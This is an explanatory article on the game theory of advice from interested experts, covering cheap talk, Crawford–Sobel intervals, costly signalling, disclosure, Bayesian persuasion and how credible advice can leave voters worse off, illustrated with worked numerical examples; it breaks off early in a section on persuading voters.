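# Strategic communication by informed advisers with divergent interests

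## Why is advice from an interested expert a problem of its own?

Strategic communication is the part of game theory that deals with advice between people who want different things. In the standard case, an adviser knows something that a decision-maker needs to know, prefers a somewhat different decision than the decision-maker does, and can say anything without penalty. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, opens with the examples of stock analysts, lobbyists and salespeople. Political scientists have used the same tools to study veto threats, campaign speeches and committees that advise a legislature. Most of the theory concerns how much the adviser can credibly say and whether listeners end up better off.

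In *Decentralized Advice*, Feddersen and Gradwohl describe a city manager who must decide whether to build a solar power plant without knowing whether it would be cost-effective. In a simplified version of their case, a single engineer has studied the site, knows the answer, and gets the contract if the plant goes ahead. The engineer is the adviser and the manager is the decision-maker. The state is the fact that the best decision depends on and that only the adviser knows, which here is whether the plant would be cost-effective. The engineer's message is whatever she tells the manager. Her bias, usually written b, is the gap between the decision she wants and the one the manager would want if he knew what she knows.

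A good plant is worth 1 to the city, a bad one loses it 3, and not building is worth 0. The manager initially thinks the plant is equally likely to be good or bad. If he thinks it is good with probability p, building is worth p − 3(1 − p) to him, which is positive only when p is above 3/4. At even odds he would lose 1 on average by building, so without advice he doesn't build and gets 0. The engineer lives in the city and shares its gains and losses in full, but she also earns a fee if the plant is built.

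Suppose the fee is 2. The engineer says "build" when the plant is good and "don't" when it is bad, and the manager follows her advice. If the plant is bad and she says "build" anyway, she collects 2 but suffers 3, so she does better by telling the truth. If the plant is good, the truth gets her 1 plus the fee. The manager can work out that she says "build" only for good sites, so he does best to follow her advice. This pattern is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own part and that beliefs follow from the pattern by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The manager now averages 1/2, since half of all sites are good and he builds on exactly those. The engineer's financial interest does no harm here because she and the manager still want the same decision whether the plant is good or bad.

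If the fee rises to 4, this no longer works. A bad plant still costs her 3, but she nets 1 from it, so she wants a "yes" in both states. If the manager trusted the word "build", she would say it about every site, and he would learn nothing from it. Changing the wording doesn't help. If one message made him more likely to build than another, she would send it in both states, so all the messages she actually sends must get the same reaction. The probabilities he holds after those messages must average to the 1/2 he started with, so at least one is below the 3/4 he needs to build. He therefore doesn't build after that message, and since he reacts the same way to the others, he never builds. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) lists the adviser who always wants "yes" alongside zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, as cases where every equilibrium is uninformative.

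Both of them lose by this, including the would-be liar. Each gets 0, whereas honest advice would have given the manager 1/2 on average and the engineer 5/2.

The jump from full honesty to no information at a fee of 3 is sharp because the decision is a yes-or-no choice about a single project. When decisions come in degrees, a moderately biased adviser can still give advice that is true but vague, as Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A salesperson who has two products and wants a sale no matter what can credibly say which one is better, according to Chakraborty and Harbaugh.

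In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) test a claim's credibility by whether it is self-signalling, meaning that the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. In their example, Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and a firm has one demanding job and one undemanding job. If Sally would be miserable in the demanding job when her ability is low, the firm can simply ask her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it regardless of her ability, "my ability is high" fails the test. "My ability is low" also fails, because she wouldn't want the firm to believe it even if it were true. With their numbers, the firm then learns nothing and gives her the undemanding job, for an average payoff of 1.5 instead of the 2 it would get if she were honest.

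Even in the friendly case, where the engineer's fee is 2, there is a second equilibrium. If the manager ignores the engineer, she has no reason to fit her words to the state and may as well talk at random, which makes him right to ignore her. Game theorists call this babbling, and it is always an equilibrium, however well the parties' interests agree. Farrell and Rabin think it is an absurd prediction for people who share a language and have no reason to lie. They argue that such people start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

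This seems right, but it is a claim about how people talk, not part of the equilibrium conditions, and it can count against informative equilibria too. In another of their examples, Sally alone knows which of two tasks is efficient. The employer can hire her for either task or give her a better-paid post in which she picks the task herself. She gets 2 from the right task and 3 from the better post. There is an equilibrium in which she reveals the efficient task and gets 2, but it survives only if the employer takes "I won't tell you" to mean one task or the other. If she could only name one of the two tasks, with no way to say "no comment", she would have to reveal the information. How much an adviser reveals can therefore depend on which messages are available to her, as well as on what she wants.

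### Cheap talk and its neighbours

The engineer's remarks are cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin define as messages that are costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Farrell (1987) had already used the same three words in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* for talk between firms thinking of entering a market. The speaker still has reason to care what he says, because the listener acts on it and the speaker has to live with the result. This answers economists who ask why anyone would tell the truth when talk is free. In the solar case with the low fee, that concern alone keeps the engineer honest.

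With the high fee, it does not, and she would like a way to be believed. Three other models of communication each provide one by changing what a message is.

She could back her advice with money. Suppose she posts a bond of 2, which goes to a charity if the plant turns out bad. The bond costs her nothing on a good site but turns her profit of 1 into a loss of 1 on a bad one, so she would offer it only for a good site, and the manager can safely build whenever she does. This is costly signalling, the subject of Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which the signal is education. The key condition, according to the London School of Economics lecture notes *Signaling and Screening* (2009), is that the signal costs less for more productive people. Talk costs everyone nothing, so it cannot separate people in this way. But even able workers have to pay for their schooling, and Autor, in a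 lecture on Spence's paper, stresses that the information may be worth less to society than it costs to convey.

The engineer could instead show evidence. Suppose she has a survey of the site that she can withhold but cannot forge. She shows it if the plant is good, so if she shows nothing, the manager concludes that the plant is bad. The same reasoning works with many grades of site. An engineer with the best survey shows it, so silence suggests something below the best. The engineer with the second-best survey then shows hers, and so on, until only the one with the worst has nothing to gain by speaking. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981, in which agents can withhold information but cannot lie. The size of the engineer's fee does not matter here, but the manager must know that she has a survey.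 If she might not have one, her silence is much weaker evidence that the plant is bad.

The last solution is for the adviser to commit to a reporting rule before learning the state, as in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). The engineer might commit to a published test that passes every good site and one in three bad sites. After a pass, the chance that the site is good is (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4, just enough for the manager to build. He now builds two times in three, though only half of all sites are good. The engineer averages 8/3, a little more than the 5/2 from complete honesty, and the manager averages 0, the same as with no advice.

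Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants to be right, when 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The best investigation for the prosecutor leads the judge to convict 60 percent of defendants, even though the judge knows that half of those convicted are innocent. The prosecutor could not achieve this with cheap talk. Similarly, an engineer who had only promised to use the test would report a pass every time they saw a bad site. Frechette (2017), in slides for an experiment on these models, classifies them by whether messages are verifiable and whether the sender can commit. Cheap talk has neither feature, disclosure has only verifiable messages, and persuasion in its basic form has only commitment. Kamenica (2019), reviewing the later literature, likewise singles out the sender's extra commitment power as what distinguishes Bayesian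 persuasion.

A result about what a manipulative adviser can achieve with commitment does not carry over to an adviser who only talks, because the second adviser must find each statement worth making at the moment of speaking, whether it is true or false.

### Why one listener does not lose on average

Can advice from someone with the wrong interests make the manager worse off than no advice? For a single rational decision-maker in equilibrium it cannot, on average, and the proof is short. Write a₀ for the decision he would take without advice, and a(m) for the one he takes after message m. When m arrives he is free to take a₀ anyway. If he does something else, it is because something else has at least as high an expected payoff given what m tells him. As this holds for every message, it holds for the average over messages:

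E[u(a(m), state)] ≥ E[u(a₀, state)]

where u is his payoff and E the average. Autor mentions the everyday version, that "in the worst case, we can ignore it". Chakraborty and Harbaugh rest the same point on a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1953 about the value of information.

The guarantee is ex ante, meaning that it judges advice by its average result over all states, before anyone knows which state holds. Advice can therefore meet it and still mislead in particular cases, through bad luck or deception. Suppose the manager cannot see the engineer's fee, but knows that three engineers in four would earn 2 and the fourth would earn 4. All of them say "build" on good sites, and the one with the large fee says it on bad sites too. The manager therefore hears "build" five times in eight, and 80 percent of those sites are good, which is enough for him to build. His average payoff is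 1/2 − 3/8 = 1/8, compared with 0 if he does not ask. Yet one time in eight he builds a bad plant because an engineer knowingly recommended it, and the city loses 3 that it would have kept if he had not asked. Someone who looked only at those cases would conclude that the advice was harmful, even though it was worth having ex ante.

That calculation assumes the manager knows what share of engineers are conflicted. Models in this literature usually assume a fully rational listener, who, as Little (2023) describes it, understands the speaker's strategy and updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose instead that the manager believes one engineer in four is conflicted, when in fact they all earn the large fee. Following the advice breaks even when one in three is conflicted, so he sees no reason to ignore it. He hears "build" every time, builds every time, and averages −1, which is worse than having no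 adviser. Too much suspicion does less harm here, since a manager who suspects everybody ignores everybody and gets 0, the same as with no adviser. The option of ignoring advice therefore doesn't protect a manager who trusts his advisers too much.

The proof also assumes that nothing except the advice changes, but other people may act differently because of the advice. For example, a cautious manager might have bought insurance against a bad plant while nobody knew whether the plant was bad. Once the insurer learns that an engineer will report to the manager before he signs, it may withdraw the offer for fear that he will buy only if the news is bad. Losing the insurance could leave the manager worse off, even though he is better informed. The proof also doesn't show that more information is always better than less. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies settings in which better outside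 information, or another adviser, harms the listener because the advisers respond by revealing less.

Advice is guaranteed not to hurt people who respond to it sensibly only if there is also a single decision-maker. Chakraborty and Harbaugh found in a model of voting that voters who hear the same advice can each respond sensibly and still all end up worse off than if the adviser had said nothing.

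## How much can a biased adviser credibly say?

When the manager could only build or not build, the engineer's advice was either fully honest or worthless. Now suppose he has already decided to build and only has to choose the size of the plant, on a scale from 0 to 1. The state s is now the best size for the city. The engineer knows s, while the manager knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She wants the plant to be larger than s by a fixed amount b. If he builds size a, his loss is (a − s)² and hers is (a − s − b)², so both mind one big miss more than several small ones that add up to the same size.

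This is the standard version of Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model. Economists call it uniform-quadratic because the states are evenly spread and the losses are squared. Because losses are squared, the manager's best choice is always the average of the sizes he still considers possible. If he learns only that s lies between 0.2 and 0.6, he builds 0.4.

### Why precise reports unravel

Let b be 0.08, and suppose the manager takes the engineer's figures at face value. If the best size is 0.40, she reports 0.48. If he anticipates this and subtracts 0.08 from whatever she says, she does better by reporting 0.56. Whatever he subtracts, she has a reason to add 0.08 more than that.

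Rounding doesn't solve the problem. If she is supposed to report to the nearest tenth and the best size is 0.34, she should say 0.3. But she wants 0.42, so she says 0.4.

The adviser's advice must be coarse enough that any two sizes she can bring about in equilibrium differ by at least 2b. Given a low size and a high size, she prefers whichever is closer to s + b, so she switches from low to high at the state c for which c + b is halfway between them. She therefore brings about the low size only in states at or below c. The manager builds the average of the states in which a message is sent, so the low size cannot be above c. The halfway point is then at least b above the low size, so the high size is at least 2b above the low size.

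With b = 0.08, the plant sizes the engineer can bring about are at least 0.16 apart, so at most seven fit on the scale. Sobel makes a similar argument for more general payoffs in his 2007 lecture notes, *Cheap Talk*. The engineer may have thousands of phrases to choose from, but phrases that lead to the same plant size count as one message.

### The intervals

The engineer wants a bigger plant when s is higher, so the states that lead to any one size form an interval, and the manager builds a plant whose size is the midpoint of that interval. In effect, she tells him only which interval s is in. Crawford and Sobel showed that equilibria take this form under much more general assumptions. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

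At the boundary between two intervals, the engineer must be indifferent between the two sizes. If she preferred the larger size there, she would also prefer it in states just below the boundary, so she would send the higher message in those states too.

This condition fixes the lengths. Let the lower interval have length ℓ and the upper one length ℓ′. Measured from the boundary, the lower midpoint is ℓ/2 down, the upper midpoint is ℓ′/2 up, and the size she wants is b up. Her ideal is equally far from both midpoints when

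ℓ/2 + b = ℓ′/2 − b, which gives ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If the two were equally long, her preference for bigger plants would lead her to choose the higher message. She chooses the lower one only if the interval above is so wide that the manager would respond to the higher message with a plant too big even for her. So an adviser who wants large plants has to be vaguer about large ones than about small ones.

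With N intervals, the first of length ℓ₁, the lengths add up to Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. The first length is positive only if N(N − 1) is less than 1/(2b). The largest N that satisfies this is

N = ⌈−1/2 + 1/2·√(1 + 2/b)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

For b = 0.08, 1/(2b) is 6.25. Three intervals fit because 3 × 2 = 6 is below 6.25, but four do not because 4 × 3 = 12 is above it. The first interval has length (1 − 0.96)/3, or about 0.013, and each later interval is 0.32 longer than the one before.

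| What she says, in effect | Best size lies between | Length | He builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tiny" | 0 and 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| "Modest" | 0.013 and 0.347 | 0.333 | 0.180 |
| "Large" | 0.347 and 1 | 0.653 | 0.673 |

At the upper boundary, 0.347, she wants 0.427, which is 0.247 away from both 0.180 and 0.673.

The manager's average squared error within an interval of length ℓ is ℓ²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability ℓ. His expected loss is therefore the sum of ℓ³/12 over the intervals, which works out as

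1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

1/(12N²) is his loss if the N intervals were equal, and the rest is the added loss from the unequal lengths that her bias forces on them. With b = 0.08, the total is about 0.00926 + 0.01707 = 0.02633, compared with 1/12, or 0.0833, without advice. Almost nine tenths of the loss with advice comes from the top interval.

The engineer's expected loss is the manager's plus b², here 0.0327. If she could commit to telling the exact truth, it would be only b², or 0.0064. The difference comes from the vagueness that his suspicion forces on her. Her bias doesn't get her bigger plants on average, because the manager corrects for it and the plants average 0.5, just as the best sizes do.

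*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses this model as a yardstick for language models and gives the figures for biases up to 0.12. The last row below follows from the same formulas.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Manager's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.0833 |

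For small biases the loss is close to b/3, so halving the bias roughly halves the loss. At b = 1/4 communication stops altogether, because not even a two-way split is credible. This is perhaps surprising, since an engineer with that bias still has a good deal in common with the manager. Both want a larger plant when s is higher, and the engineer would hate a plant of size 0.9 on a site where the best size is 0.1.

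### Which equilibrium should we expect?

The formula for N gives the largest possible number of intervals, but equilibria with fewer intervals also exist. With b = 0.08 there are three equilibria: babbling, one with two intervals of lengths 0.34 and 0.66, and the three-interval one. The manager's losses are 0.0833, 0.0272 and 0.0263 respectively, so going from babbling to two intervals provides nearly all the benefit.

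Applied work usually assumes the equilibrium with the most intervals. Both parties prefer it before the engineer learns the state, since her average loss exceeds the manager's by the same constant in every equilibrium. But Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, do not find this a compelling reason to expect it, because the engineer already knows the state when she speaks. If s is 0.42, she wants a plant of exactly 0.5. Babbling gives her that, while the three-interval equilibrium gives her 0.673.

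Game theorists have standard ways to discard implausible equilibria, most of which restrict what a listener may believe after an unexpected message. Those restrictions don't help here, because an adviser who babbles can use every available message, leaving none unexpected. Farrell proposed a stronger test in 1993, which assumes that some messages always remain unused. Under this test, a listener should believe an unused message if its claim is self-signalling. But when the uniform-quadratic model has several equilibria, the test rejects all of them.

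Chen and colleagues suggest a milder condition, "no incentive to separate". An equilibrium meets it if the adviser, in the lowest state, does not wish the decision-maker knew the state. In the example, the engineer at s = 0 wants a plant of 0.08. If the manager knew the state, he would build nothing, which is 0.08 away from what she wants. Babbling misses her preferred size by 0.42 and the two-interval equilibrium misses it by 0.09, so both fail. The three-interval equilibrium gives her a plant of 0.007, which misses by 0.073, so it passes.

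The same thing happens for other biases. An equilibrium fails the test exactly when its first interval is longer than 4b, and in that case an equilibrium with one more interval exists. Only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes.

The engineer at s = 0 can plausibly make herself believed because the manager suspects her of overstating, so "the best plant is tiny" goes against her presumed interest. Chen and colleagues support this by supposing that she has documents that can prove the best size is no larger than some figure. The engineer at s = 0 would use them to break any equilibrium that fails the test, and the documents would create no new equilibria. (If the documents could instead prove that the best size is no *smaller* than some figure, she would reveal everything, as with the site survey.) Chen and colleagues also add a small chance that the adviser always tells the truth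 and the listener always believes her, or a small penalty for lying, and then shrink these to zero. The equilibria that remain in the limit pass the test.

This argument requires the adviser to send higher messages in higher states. Without that condition, in a version of the model with finitely many states, messages and actions, every equilibrium of the original game can survive the small chance of an honest adviser and a credulous listener.

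Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) start from that condition in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*. They assume that adviser and decision-maker share an ordering of the messages, so that a higher message never comes from a lower state and never leads to a lower action. Suppose b = 0.05, there are three messages, and the engineer begins by dividing the scale at 0.25 and 0.75. The manager's best replies are the midpoints of the intervals, 0.125, 0.5 and 0.875. Given those replies, the engineer does better by dividing the scale at 0.2625 and 0.6375. The manager adjusts his replies, the engineer then moves her divisions to about 0.241 and 0.584, and the process settles at 0.133 and 0.467, the boundaries of the three-interval equilibrium. Any other starting point leads to the same boundaries.

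This process rules out babbling. If the engineer always sends the middle message, the manager must, under the shared ordering, read the unused low message as s = 0 and the unused high one as s = 1. In some states, the engineer would then do better by sending one of those messages.

The case for the most informative equilibrium therefore depends on a shared language in which "more" never means "less". This is a modest assumption for people who speak the same language and know each other's interests. Still, it is safer to treat the formula for N as an upper limit than as a forecast. No equilibrium has more than N intervals, but a manager used to ignoring his engineers may learn less than the most informative equilibrium allows.

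### An adviser who always wants more

Some advisers do not care about the state. A salesperson on commission may want the customer to think as highly of a product as possible, whether it is good or bad. On a single issue, she can say nothing credible, for the same reason as the engineer with the fee of 4.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh point out that an adviser lacks credibility when she prefers estimates further in one direction along the whole scale. An adviser with equally fixed aims can be informative if her preference doesn't run in a single direction. For example, a journalist may want the public to believe that a new policy is either a triumph or a disaster, because anything in between makes a dull story. If the policy's success is uniformly distributed on [0,1], reporting "below half" moves the public's estimate to 1/4 and reporting "above half" moves it to 3/4. Both estimates are equally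 far from the middle, so she has no reason to lie.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that an adviser who always wants the listener's estimates to be higher on every issue can still communicate credibly if she knows about at least two issues. Suppose a salesperson sells products A and B, whose qualities are independent and uniform on [0,1], and wants to maximize the sum of the customer's estimates of the two qualities. With no information, the customer estimates each quality at 1/2.

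If she says "A is better", the customer raises his estimate of A to 2/3, the average of the larger of two uniform draws, and lowers his estimate of B to 1/3. If she says "B is better", the estimates are reversed. They sum to 1 in both cases, so she gains nothing by lying about which is better. "Both are excellent" would raise the sum if he believed it, but she would say it about every pair of products, so he doesn't. The comparison is credible because praising one product lowers his estimate of the other.

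This example is symmetric, but a real adviser may care more about one issue than another. Chakraborty and Harbaugh consider a news network that knows how serious two political scandals are, one over bribery and one over expenses. The network wants its audience to think both are serious, but it values a point of perceived seriousness on bribery four times as much as a point on expenses. A plain comparison is no longer credible, because the network would always say "bribery is worse", which gives it 4 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 3, while "expenses is worse" gives it only 4 × 1/3 + 2/3 = 2.

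The audience can correct for this by interpreting the network's emphasis differently. Suppose the network emphasises expenses whenever the seriousness of the expenses scandal exceeds 0.32 + 0.36 times that of the bribery scandal, and otherwise emphasises bribery. If the seriousness of each scandal is uniformly distributed, emphasising expenses moves the audience's estimates to about 0.74 for expenses and 0.44 for bribery, while emphasising bribery moves them to 0.26 for expenses and 0.56 for bribery. The network's payoff is 2.5 in either case. The audience discounts the story that the network is known to favour, so emphasising it raises that story's estimate only a little and lowers the other's a lot.

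A dividing rule of this kind exists whatever the slant and whatever the distribution of the states. If the two scandals are the axes of a square, a straight line through an interior point splits the possible states into two regions, and the network reports which region contains the true state. At the starting angle, one report may be more attractive to the network by some amount. When the line has turned gradually through half a circle, it is back where it began, but the regions have swapped names, so the same report is now less attractive by that amount. The difference changes smoothly from positive to negative, so at some angle it is zero and the network has no reason to lie. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem from topology extends this result to more than two issues.

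The adviser can then divide each region again in the same way. If her payoff is a weighted sum of the estimates, as the network's is, she can continue until the audience knows almost everything along all dimensions but one. But the expected value of the weighted sum never changes. However long the network talks, its audience's estimate of four times bribery plus expenses stays at 2.5. Similarly, the customer can learn a lot about how A compares with B, but his estimate of their combined quality stays at 1.

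### When does the adviser gain from talking?

A weighted-sum adviser can speak credibly but gains nothing from it, because every message is worth the same to her as silence. Other advisers do gain if their payoff is quasiconvex in the estimates, meaning that an average of two estimates is never worth more to the adviser than the better of the two. Such an adviser would rather the listener think highly of one thing and poorly of another than moderately of both.

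In equilibrium, every message the adviser uses gives her the same payoff. The estimate the listener would hold without advice is an average of the estimates her messages produce. If her payoff is quasiconvex in the listener's estimate, that average cannot give her a higher payoff than the messages do. She therefore does at least as well by talking as by staying silent, in every state.

A salesperson who earns a commission on whichever product she sells is in this position. Suppose the value to the customer of walking away is also uniform on [0,1] and known only to him. He buys the product with the higher estimated value if that estimate exceeds the value of walking away. Without advice, the higher estimate is 1/2, and he buys half the time. If she tells him which product is better, the higher estimate rises to 2/3, and he buys two-thirds of the time. His average payoff also rises, from 0.625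 to 0.722.

With a quasiconcave payoff, where averages are worth at least as much as the worse of the two extremes, the result reverses and talk can only hurt the adviser. Auctions provide examples of both kinds of payoff. Suppose a seller knows two attributes of an object, and each bidder has his own private weights on them. If she says nothing, everybody bids 1/2. If she says which attribute is stronger, bidders who put more weight on that attribute bid more and the others bid less. The winner pays the second-highest bid. With n bidders and uniformly distributed weights, that bid averages (2/3)·n/(n + 1), which is 0.44 with two bidders, 0.50 with three and 0.53 with four, so the seller gains from talking only if there are at least four bidders.

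With two bidders, she would rather keep quiet. So, as with Sally and her two tasks, an informative equilibrium holds only if the bidders interpret "no comment" as one of the two claims.

### A general test for fixed aims

In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) worked out how much an adviser can gain from talk when her aims do not depend on the state. They started from the result, as restated in *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023), that such an adviser must expect the same payoff from every message she sends in equilibrium.

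The adviser's payoff can be drawn as a curve over the listener's beliefs. The most she can get by talking is the quasiconcave envelope of this curve, which is the lowest curve on or above it that never dips and rises again. Talk can therefore raise her payoff in a valley to the height of the lower of the two peaks on either side. If she could commit to a reporting rule in advance, she could reach the concave envelope, which resembles a string pulled tight over the top of the curve. *Information Design in Cheap Talk* (2022) compares the two envelopes.

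In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor gets 0 when the judge thinks guilt is less likely than not, and 1 otherwise. Plotted against the judge's probability of guilt, this payoff steps up once and has no valley, so talk alone gains the prosecutor nothing when 30 percent of defendants are guilty. A string stretched tight over the payoff curve is at 0.6 at that point, which matches the 60 percent conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve by committing in advance to a rule for what to report.

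To get a curve with a valley, suppose a site suits either solar or gas, with even odds. The right plant is again worth 1 to the city and the wrong one loses it 3, so the manager builds only if he is at least 75 percent sure which is right. A contractor knows which is right but doesn't care what happens to the city. She earns 3 from a solar plant, 2 from a gas plant and nothing if the manager waits.

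Fully honest advice is not an equilibrium, because she would say "solar" every time to get the larger fee. In one equilibrium, she says "solar" for every solar site and for one in three gas sites. After hearing "solar", the manager is 75 percent sure the site is solar, which leaves him indifferent between building and waiting, and he builds two times in three. Saying "solar" therefore earns her 2/3 × 3 = 2 on average, the same as saying "gas", so she has no reason to prefer either. Her payoff in the valley between 2 and 3 rises to 2, whereas with commitment she could have averaged 8/3.

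The manager averages 1/3 in this equilibrium, all of it from the times when the adviser says "gas". If she earned 2 from either plant, she would have no reason to lie, and complete honesty would be an equilibrium in which he averages 1 and she still gets 2. The extra fee for solar therefore lowers his average by 2/3 without raising hers.

*Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2019) restates the test in terms of guarantees. The adviser can obtain a payoff of z if she has a set of messages that would each give her at least z. If a message would give her more, she can make it less informative until it gives her only z, as the contractor does with "solar". The same test applies when the number of messages is limited, but the set must stay within that limit.

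### What if her motives are not quite known?

All these advisers tell the truth because they have nothing to gain by lying, but they have nothing to lose by it either. A small bias that the listener can't see may therefore be enough to stop them from telling the truth. Suppose the salesperson earns a slightly higher commission on one of the two products, and the customer doesn't know which one or how much higher. Almost every salesperson then strictly prefers one of the two messages, whatever the products are like, so her message reflects her commission and tells the customer nothing about quality. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) reports that Diehl and Kuzmics proved in 2021 that no informative communication remains in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's model when the listener is uncertain about the adviser's payoff in this way.

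Chakraborty and Harbaugh had looked at more limited forms of uncertainty. Some communication is still possible if the adviser knows about more issues than there are possible kinds of adviser. For example, a salesperson who might favour either of two companies can still be informative about three products. Some communication is also possible if the listener is nearly certain of the adviser's slant.

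It is hard to say how much the negative result matters in practice, because the temptation it relies on may be tiny. A salesperson who dislikes lying more than she likes a few extra pence of commission would still be honest. But the results suggest that disclosing an adviser's interests is more useful when she is comparing several things than when she is rating one. On a single issue, disclosure can even make communication worse, as it does in models that Chakraborty and Harbaugh cite.

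## How can credible advice leave a group of voters worse off?

A lone decision-maker can ignore advice he distrusts, so it cannot hurt him on average. A committee member can also ignore advice, but he can't stop his colleagues from acting on it. In *Expert advice to a voting body*, the political scientist Keith Schnakenberg (2015) modeled an adviser who privately knows what a policy proposal would do and talks to a set of voters before they vote on whether to adopt it. He found that she can use her information to lower every voter's ex ante payoff.

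In a simple example, three voters, A, B and C, decide by majority whether to pass a proposal. If it fails, each gets 0. If it passes, one of them loses 3 and the other two gain 1 each. Only the adviser knows who would lose, and the voters think each of the three is equally likely to be the loser.

| State | A gets | B gets | C gets | Who wants it to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | −3 | 1 | 1 | B and C |
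| B pays | 1 | −3 | 1 | A and C |
| C pays | 1 | 1 | −3 | A and B |
| Average | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | |

Without advice, each voter expects to lose 1/3 if the proposal passes, so they all vote no and get 0. If the adviser wants the proposal to pass in every state and truthfully announces who will pay, the two voters who gain vote yes. The proposal then always passes, and each voter loses 1/3 on average.

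The adviser tells the truth, and she has no reason to lie because the proposal passes whichever name she gives. The voters are right to believe her, and each votes for what is best for him given what he has heard.

The adviser's honesty is also more robust than that of the salesperson with two products, who stops being informative once she might earn slightly more on one of them. Here the name the adviser announces changes who votes yes, but not the outcome. The voters don't need to know how much she wants the proposal, or whether she wants it more in some states than in others, as long as she wants it in all of them.

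However, the adviser has to be equally sure of each pair of votes. Suppose A misses one meeting in ten and an absence counts as a no. "A pays" is then the safest message, because B and C always turn up, and if they believed it she would send it in every state. As with the contractor who preferred solar, that message has to become less reliable. In one equilibrium, she says "A pays" whenever it is true and half the time when it isn't. B then breaks even by voting yes after hearing it, and votes yes nine times in ten. The proposal passes 90 percent of the time in every state and each voter averages −0.3, so the advice does nearly as much damage even though it is much vaguer.

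In the original example, after the message "A pays", A would like to go back to rejecting the proposal, but B and C outvote him. They gain 1 each and he loses 3, but the proposal still passes because majority rule gives each vote equal weight, however much the voter stands to gain or lose. B and C are each in A's position when the message names them instead.

All three would therefore agree in advance to exclude the adviser, but once she has spoken, two of them no longer want to keep to that agreement. In his doctoral dissertation, *Communication in Collective Choice Environments*, Schnakenberg (2014) had already concluded that members of a collective body are often better off gathering no information than relying on an expert who appeals to different coalitions at different times.

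### Majorities with no member in common

If one voter were on the winning side after every message, he would always get the outcome he wanted given what he had heard, so advice could not leave him worse off, just as if he decided alone. For advice to leave every voter worse off, each must therefore be on the losing side after at least one message. In the example, the winning majorities are B and C, A and C, and A and B, so no voter belongs to all three.

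The same fact lies behind a much older problem with voting. Suppose voter A ranks three options Z, X, Y from best to worst, while B ranks them X, Y, Z and C ranks them Y, Z, X. Then A and B prefer X to Y, B and C prefer Y to Z, and A and C prefer Z to X. This is a voting cycle. Whatever the group chooses, some majority would rather have something else. Each voter has a consistent ranking, so none can belong to all three majorities, which would require preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

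Schnakenberg proved that every voting rule that allows such cycles also allows an adviser to persuade voters in a way that lowers their welfare. The Nakamura number, which is the smallest number of winning coalitions with no member common to all of them, helps explain why. A winning coalition is any set of voters that can pass a proposal. Kenjiro Nakamura proved in 1979 that a rule can produce a cycle only if there are at least that many options. The number is three for simple majority rule, except with four voters, when it is four. If some voter has a veto, that voter belongs to every winning coalition, so the number is infinite.

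An adviser can make every voter worse off under any voting rule with a finite Nakamura number, meaning that some collection of winning coalitions has no common member. Suppose each coalition in that collection has its own equally likely state, in which its members gain 1 from the proposal and everyone else loses a larger amount. If the adviser announces the state, the coalition that gains passes the proposal. Every voter is outside at least one of the coalitions, so if the losses are large enough, every voter's average payoff is negative. Without advice, they would all have voted no.

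How large the losses must be depends on the rule. Suppose a proposal needs k votes out of n, everyone who votes yes gains 1, and everyone else loses L. The group as a whole then gains at least k − (n − k)L each time. The members can't all lose on average unless this is negative, which requires L to be more than k/(n − k). If the burden rotates evenly among the members, any loss above that figure is enough. For a committee of nine:

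| Votes needed | Fewest winning coalitions with no common member | Loss must be more than |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 9 | No such collection | No loss is enough |

A committee that needs eight votes out of nine can still end up worse off in principle, but only from a proposal that harms one member more than eight times as much as it benefits each of the others. The theorem concerns what is possible, and how often real proposals fit this pattern is an empirical question.

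The theorem also applies only to advisers who want a proposal to pass. Unanimity rules out cycles and protects voters from those advisers, but it doesn't protect them from one who wants the proposal to fail. Suppose three voters must all agree to a proposal that will make one of them lose 1 and the other two gain 2 each. Without advice, each expects to gain 1, so the proposal passes. If an adviser who dislikes it truthfully announces who will lose, that voter vetoes it, and everyone gets 0 instead of an expected 1. Under unanimity each voter can stop a proposal alone, so the blocking coalitions (sets of voters large enough to stop a proposal) have no member in common.

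### Voters who would agree if they knew the facts

So far, the proposal has hurt somebody in every state, so the voters would disagree even if they knew the state. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows that an adviser can also harm a majority of voters when all of them would agree if they knew the state. The adviser is a politician who wants a proposal approved and can commit in advance to a public experiment, such as a pilot scheme, that reveals something about the proposal's effects.

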